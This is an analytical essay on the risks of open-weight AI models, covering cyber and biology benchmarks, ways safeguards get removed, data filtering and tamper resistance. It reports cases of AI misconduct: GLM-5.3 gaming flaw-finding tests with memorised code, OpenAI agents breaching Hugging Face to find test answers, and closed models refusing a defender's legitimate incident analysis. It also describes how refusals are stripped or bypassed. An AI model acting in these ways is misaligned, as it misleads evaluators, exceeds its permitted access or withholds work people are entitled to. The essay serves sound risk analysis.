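Another laboratory trial, with current models, would be the most useful evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 result and one another's forecasts. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

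A trial of the same size would probably detect an effect that large, but detecting a doubling would take many more people. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2%. Easier tasks would reduce that number. The trial should also include trained biologists, since they might get further with a model's help than novices do.

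A study would need three groups to isolate the effect of open release: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a closed model with its safeguards on, and one with the internet and the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed. None of the studies described here had all three. Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group, and Hong and colleagues had no group using a closed model with its filters on.

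If the group with the altered open-weight model did several times better than both other groups, supporters of open release could no longer argue that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If the trial was large enough to detect a doubling and that group did no better than the group with the safeguarded closed model, people who want those weights withheld should accept that withholding them would do little to prevent a biological attack.

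## Does open release help attackers or defenders in cybersecurity?

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability far more easily than its effect on biological weapons. They build a mock office network, let the model attack it, and measure how far it gets. Such a test can't establish whether spreading a capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance), because that also depends on how defenders of real networks use the same model.

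### When publishing a flaw helps defenders

When security researchers publish a software flaw, they show criminals where to attack, but they also push the program's maker to fix it. Seger and colleagues argue that publication often helps defenders more, because a fix can be complete and spread automatically. Their argument draws on *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Attackers also gain less if they lack the skill to use the flaw, and defenders gain more if publication brings more people to work on a fix. A flaw in a web browser usually meets these conditions, because engineers can change a few lines of code and most copies then update themselves.

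Many dangers can't be fixed with a quick software update. Nobody can send an update to people's immune systems. Even in computing, a hospital scanner may run software that its maker no longer supports, and a power company can't restart a control system every time a patch appears. Phishing exploits people's trust, which no patch can fix.

Open-source programmers have a related argument, which the programmer Eric Raymond summed up in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If enough people read a program's code, somebody will soon notice each flaw. But people don't always read it. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the web relied on, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. An AI model could read the code of every neglected project at little cost. I think this is a better argument for open weights than the usual one, that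 outsiders can study the model itself, because program code is readable and weights are not. However, attackers can use the same model to read the same code.

Disclosing one flaw gives defenders one thing to fix, but releasing a capable model that finds flaws may give them thousands. Every organisation that uses the affected software then has to install the patches. Someone close to a frontier laboratory told the Financial Times that finding and exploiting flaws is easier than patching everything in time (*Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*). The programmer jyn thinks AI can now find and fix flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes installed.

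Patches can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. A model that does this quickly leaves people who are slow to update more exposed to attack.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The most detailed measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed about ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

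AISI also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had made no special effort to get their best performance.

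The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though each DeepSeek attempt would typically not get as far.

American testers also found a gap of about four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but closed models had improved a great deal since Opus 4.6. One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A model gets the flawed version and the patch, and has to write the most powerful attack it can using the flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.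 It also solved 39% of a set of 285 hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

Also in July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. The most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average.

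Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone first gave it a way in.

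In the joint test, the closed models ran with their outer filters off, while ordinary customers get them with the filters on. The test therefore compares the models' capabilities without those filters, which is the right comparison for predicting what people will be able to download in a few months. But it understates how useful open-weight models are to criminals today, who have to choose between a weaker model that will help and a stronger one that may refuse, and whose provider may report the attempt or close the account.

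The value of the head start that Brockman described depends on the size of this gap. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations fix half of their remaining flaws every three months. The share still open after t months is

2^(−t/3)

The share of these flaws still open is 10% after ten months, 20% after seven and 40% after four. If the gap shrank from ten months to four, attackers would find four times as many of them open. Delay would make no difference to flaws in equipment that nobody can update.

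### The GLM-5.3 release

In its July analysis, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3, the model that prompted Greg Brockman's warning, came close to doing so. Z.AI announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for safety checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

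Z.AI had built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without starting a new model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI wrote that cyber capability had developed "faster than we expected". The card gives these scores:

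| Model | CyberGym (finding known flaws) | ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | ExploitBench (building exploits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 77.2% | 39 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 80.0% | 70 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 84.5% | 130 | 54.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 247 | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 293 | 76.5% |

The models perform similarly at finding flaws but very differently at exploiting them. This favors defenders, who mostly need to find and fix flaws, while attackers also have to turn them into working attacks. But GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation scores only two months later, so this advantage may not last.

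The scores for finding flaws may also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. Memorizing the original program helps a model spot a planted change, but it helps much less with a flaw that has been there from the start. CyberGym may have a similar weakness, because its flaws are already known and the corrected code may have been in the model's training data.

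Z.AI presented the release as a benefit to defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.AI also claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. Anthropic says the selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. Both figures come from the developers, and neither measures how many users have installed the fixes. Still, they suggest that defenders can find flaws on a large scale with either open or restricted models.

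Z.AI also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. It published them after the safety checks, and the model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Some people may have downloaded it more than once, but the figure suggests how hopeless a recall would be.

### Anthropic's report and the replies

On 29 September, Anthropic called the release of GLM-5.3 a serious risk. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available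 to malicious users, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has a commercial reason to warn people off a cheap rival. jyn pointed out this motive but thought Anthropic was right. Z.AI's own figures support the comparison with Mythos Preview. Z.AI reported 54% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57%. The match is approximate, because the two testers used different set-ups and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.AI did. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

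Testers that don't sell AI models also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In a test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once and refused none of the 13. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

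Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, replied on 6 October. According to Blanco's summary, he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the longer term, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine. Later that autumn, Lambert saw a wave of flaw disclosures, which he called "Black October", as the start of real cyber risks.

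### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which were looking for the answers to a test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. The company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several passwords or similar credentials, but it found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

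To analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, the investigators first sent it to leading closed models through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

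The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because the model ran in-house, they sent no attack data or credentials to another company during this analysis.

Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but this was a real emergency, and its account became more specific when the models that refused were later named. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before they needed one.

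A closed provider could prevent such refusals by checking defenders' identities in advance and giving them a less restricted version. Anthropic has already given selected organisations access to Mythos. But an organisation that needs help at the weekend may not have applied beforehand, and one that can't send its passwords to another company needs a model it can run itself.

The investigators did not need a model especially good at attacking. GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models at building exploits, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. The case therefore strongly supports making good open-weight models available. It gives much less support to publishing one that can build exploits as well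 as Mythos can, unless the two skills can't be separated. Moonshot tried to separate them by filtering the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Some of the clearest cases of AI-assisted hacking so far, including the Hugging Face breach, involve closed models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what the Financial Times calls the first reported AI espionage campaign. Anthropic believed a Chinese state-sponsored group had coordinated the campaign. The group had manipulated the company's coding product. This shows that closed models don't keep out skilled attackers, but a provider can sometimes catch them. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have seen the activity.

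There is less evidence about open models. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is the software around a model, and open-source agents can run on closed models too, so the attack isn't necessarily evidence against releasing model weights.

Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios. But he also said that much of the AI-made attack code found in real use was not very good, and he thought most criminals still lacked the skill to scale up their attacks with AI as much as they wanted.

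Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, argued in an interview with ChinaTalk that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly because it let them fix bugs in huge numbers. He also expected governments to train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into powerful weapons. Unlike ordinary criminals, governments have the money and expertise to do this, and nobody could withdraw the model they started from. Saxe nevertheless called for the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. His position makes sense if defenders can't recall the models and have to spend their effort on repairing software.

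Public reports do not yet show that open weights have caused a large rise in successful attacks. Counting attacks by model will probably never settle the question, because attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used. Defenders could instead measure the time between a patch's publication and the first attack on unpatched machines. If that time fell sharply after a release like GLM-5.3 while organisations patched no faster, attackers would be gaining more from AI than defenders. Researchers would still have to work out how much of the change came from open-weight models, perhaps by checking whether it followed the release of those models or of comparable closed models a few months earlier.

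## Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

People who want to withhold dangerous models assume that a published model's safeguards won't last. If a developer could publish a model that stayed safe however people altered it, much of the case for withholding models would no longer apply, because it would matter far less that nobody could monitor the users or recall the weights. Supporters of open release would get the scrutiny and competition they want without helping anyone build a weapon.

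Hedlin's plan to spread safe American models depends on safeguards that survive release, and Asawa and Gonzalez's dilemma exists because nobody has them yet. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei suggested that modular training, which keeps dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model, might make open-weight models safer.

### Safeguards around a model and inside it

A closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from its weights, so people who download an open-weight model don't get these safeguards unless they install something similar. Alibaba and IBM publish companion filters, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, for their open-weight models. These help a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable such filters.

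Developers also train safeguards into the weights, usually by fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests. These safeguards come with the download, but researchers agree that people can remove them cheaply. Refusal training changes a model's behavior much more than the information stored in its weights, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation.

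Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to alter one themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without noticing.

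### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't recover knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology related to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with the worrying documents removed.

Their filter worked in two stages. The first searched each document for words on a list of specialist biology terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small language model checked whether the remaining documents were about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document flagged by the first.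 This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase, including many harmless ones.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

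The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of text, which the University of Oxford (2025) equates to up to 25,000 papers. Earlier safeguards had held for less than a tenth as long.

That is a big improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless biology collection and its test questions, and a truly dangerous collection might require rarer expertise. The need for that expertise could stop an amateur, but probably not a government weapons programme that already employs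 such experts.

Filtering also doesn't stop people from giving a model the missing knowledge later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. An attacker could do the same with a textbook or a web search. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the information may not need the model. But human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether large models that know a subject likewise search better than models that don't. If they do, filtering would still make a model less useful to an attacker with internet access.

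O'Brien and colleagues also added a second defence, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject. This made the models much worse at using the supplied passages, but none of the defences they tested withstood every attack. In another experiment, they trained models on false biology to try to make the true facts harder to learn. This barely helped, and often raised the models' scores.

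Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 400 times larger than the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters each. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless text that remains. Filtering also seems hard to get right. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology with the same filters it had used for GPT-4o. Yet Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests as evidence that this filtering was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

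Filtering can make a model less useful for legitimate work in ways that general tests don't measure. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the virology that the developer removed, and would have to find a different model or supply the knowledge separately.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on general programming skill, but Moonshot tried to do so for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had found the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in the training text and security tasks among the model's practice exercises.

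Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the general programming material. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports.

The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program's code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

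| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the model would have scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and they removed only about a sixth of that gain. All four percentages are also consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks with the cuts, a difference that could be due to chance.

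The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot built the model on Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 already knew about hacking. Much of the rest of its hacking ability probably came from programming skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. The model still programs well. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The cuts therefore can't have damaged its programming much, though measuring the damage would require giving the uncut version the same test.

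On 8 December the UK's AI Security Institute published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In tests on simulated company networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro became the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which dates from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on one small network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model got through the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done so. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that Kimi could break into a well-defended company.

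Kimi refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, so the testers did not have to modify it. An attacker would likewise have had no refusals to remove for similar tasks.

Moonshot kept to its stated aim, since better closed models already existed. But under this aim, every new release can be about as dangerous as the closed models of a few months earlier. The institute thinks the four-to-seven-month gap it estimated in July has broadly held, so there is no sign yet that the cuts gave defenders more time.

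### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers accept that a model will learn dangerous things, and they try to make its refusals harder to remove. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two such methods and reports that simple attacks defeated both. In the first, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to fine-tune the model for harm, measures how harmful it becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt achieves less. The second, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning backfire by damaging the model.

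These methods can also make a model less useful. O'Brien and colleagues decided against TAR because it required a lot of computing power and was hard to get working. In earlier tests, it had also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of methods, the best last for only several hundred steps. This is probably because inventors train a model against a narrow set of attacks, while outsiders can try others.

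*TamperBench* (2026) provides a common test that would make the claims easier to compare, and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper resistance and want developers such as DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI to invest more in it. That is reasonable as a research programme, but a developer can't yet rely on any of these methods to justify publishing a dangerous model.

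### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

With data filtering, a developer must choose between a model with knowledge of virology and one without it, or pay to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic.

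According to Anthropic, the developer adds extra units to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it reaches a text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training algorithm changes only the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

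One training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model with four modules, since each module can be kept or deleted. A company could in principle sell approved laboratories access to the full model through an API and publish the weights with all four modules deleted. It would have to delete them completely, because anyone who downloaded the weights could switch a disabled module back on.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a subject's module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. In larger models, deletion reduced ability in the subject more, while the loss in other subjects stayed small. That trend is encouraging, because the method would be of little use if it worked only on small models.

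The online summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the work as preliminary and says that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. Even if the method, GRAM, works at full size, it will probably share the main weakness of filtering, which is that people can give the model the missing knowledge after release. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that future models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. GRAM also relies on the developer to sort the training text correctly. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that sorting will be hardest for hacking, since much of the relevant skill may come from ordinary programming text.

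### What is still unsolved, and what would count as success

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern the training data. Nobody knows how well filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending a network, or how much more data a developer must remove as models grow. Researchers also have no tamper-resistant way to stop a model from using harmful information that someone gives it.

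As a step between closed and open release, a developer could let users run part of a model while its own servers run the rest, so that it could still cut off access. The two parts would have to exchange data for every fragment of text, which would slow the model, and researchers don't know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. Casper and colleagues see this arrangement as a possible stage before full release. Developers can also put hidden marks in published weights to trace copies, but common modifications can make current marks undetectable.

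Developers report little about their work on safeguards that could survive release. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after hostile fine-tuning. Other developers may have done such work without publishing it, but they have little commercial incentive to.

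Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so a developer can only hope to make this too burdensome. A test of success therefore has to define "too burdensome", and the most useful comparison is with what attackers can already get. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology before publishing it. The developer could first give the weights to an independent team, along with a large budget, specialist papers and web search, and ask the team to restore the dangerous ability. The safeguard would have worked if, after several months, the altered model gave people no more help with virology than the best model they could already download. The model would also have to remain good enough at everything else to be worth publishing.

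If the team did much better than that, the safeguard would have failed, even if the work was hard, because one group could upload its version for everyone else. The team's budget should therefore match that of the richest group likely to share its version. The team should also be able to use the best closed models, because attackers may have equally good open-weight tools within a year, and the published weights will still be in circulation then.

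## What became of the warnings after 2019

People deciding how seriously to take today's warnings about biology and hacking often look at how earlier warnings turned out. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers and politicians warned about several text and image models. Some of the harms they predicted occurred, but often through a different model or through people who didn't intend them.

### Spam and propaganda after GPT-2

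OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, fake comments, spam and phishing, but many researchers thought these fears were exaggerated. Four years later there was still little sign of such misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* in March 2023 that they could find no documented case of malicious use, apart from a research study.

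Many people misused language models to save time or make money. Students handed in machine-written homework. A question-and-answer site and a science-fiction magazine were flooded with machine-written submissions. The news site CNET published machine-written investment advice full of errors, and a university offended its students with a machine-written condolence message after a shooting.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought people had misunderstood what limits a scammer. The hard part is finding the few people who will fall for the message, not writing it. Some scammers therefore make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. Suppose a plausible email brings 10,000 replies, of which 100 lead to a payment, while an absurd one brings 500 replies, of which 50 do. A scammer who answers every reply in person needs 100 conversations per victim with the plausible email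 and only 10 with the absurd one, so the absurd email yields more victims for the same amount of work.

When a model can hold the conversations for almost nothing, the plausible email becomes the better choice for the scammer, because it brings in twice as many victims. GPT-2 could not hold such conversations, but later models can. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini warned that these models could research each victim and write back and forth at length, and that they had become about 100 times cheaper in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor also considered personal conversation the biggest threat.

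In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* described the use of AI content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although data on how common it is remained scarce. The warning about fraud therefore came true, but years late and with much better models. The evidence on propaganda is weaker. The same report notes that AI-written content can be as effective as human writing in experiments, but such results don't show that a real campaign would change an election.

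### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than three million threads from a board on the website 4chan where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. His bots then wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days, posing as people. According to The Gradient (2022), users soon guessed from the volume of posts that a bot was writing them.

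Kilcher also put the model's weights on Hugging Face. The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner said that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, and others feared that people would use the model to harass users of other sites. According to Fortune (2022), Kilcher replied that he had twice asked for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm, or even a likely one that people could not already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J.

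The second half of his reply is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, since anyone with some skill could have fine-tuned GPT-J the same way. The Gradient answered that he had done the work for people without that skill. It found his demand for an example of harm absurd so soon after the release, and compared it to publishing a malware toolkit and pointing out a few days later that nobody had shown any damage. Kilcher could also have sent the model to researchers who emailed him, as he offered to do with his records of the experiment.

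Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere. Later that month Liang and Reich (2022), two Stanford professors, published a statement condemning Kilcher, which 360 people had signed by 5 July. They objected to his deceptive use of the bots, but accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be justified, for example to learn to detect it. The signatories included people sympathetic to open release, such as Sam Bowman, who had criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, and Narayanan, who would soon question the alarm over LLaMA.

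The posts were the only certain harm, and Kilcher thought they made little difference on a board already full of abuse. Nobody seems to have documented a later campaign that used the downloaded copies, though investigators would struggle to trace anonymous abuse to a particular model.

### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. On launch day, Meta's Yann LeCun tweeted that it would turn a typed prompt into a paper with references and formulas, according to *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022). Michael Black, a director at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that it would write papers that looked authoritative but were wrong, according to *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language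 model*.

Users found that it did, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* quotes LeCun's complaint: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also argued that the misuse people feared from language models had mostly not happened.

LeCun had a point about deliberate misuse, but Black had a different worry. A student who asks Galactica for a summary and believes the answer is using it as Meta advertised. The withdrawal was also an odd precaution. Meta shut the website, which it controlled, but anyone could still get the model's code, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. The shutdown therefore cut off only people who lacked the skill to run the model themselves.

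Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Millions of people used it even though it also produced plausible falsehoods, which VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* describes as a problem with language models in general. Galactica's critics were right about the flaw, but any who thought the public would refuse a product that had it were wrong.

### Stable Diffusion and sexual images

The warning that most clearly came true was about images. People were already making fake sexual images of real women when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the word "deepfake" was familiar enough for Cameron at OpenAI to call the model "deep fakes for text". Yet people arguing about its release talked mostly about propaganda. CSET's review of the 2019 debate mentions deepfake videos only as one of several worrying background trends.

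In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, after they had already leaked. Anyone could then run a capable image model in private, switch off its filter and fine-tune it on photographs of a particular person. The company presented open release as a way to make the technology available to everyone, and many artists and programmers welcomed it.

People went on to use open image models to make abusive sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues later judged that these models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, and the Internet Watch Foundation found that people who generate images of child sexual abuse prefer open models. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists sexual images made without consent among the well-documented harms of AI, though again without reliable figures on how many there are. Releasing the weights does make a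 difference here, because the operator of a closed service could block such requests.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it meant to share only with approved researchers. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta gave the weights to 4,000 people outside the company, and someone posted them on 4chan within days. The leak was unsurprising, since if each of 4,000 people has even a 0.1% independent chance of leaking a file, a leak is about 98% likely.

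Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. In June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks, and warned of possible fraud, malware and harassment.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that malicious misuse was about to surge, and they proposed a way to test this. LLaMA was by then the most capable language model that anyone could download, so they wrote that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious misuse had appeared after a few months. They took no position on whether developers should publish such models.

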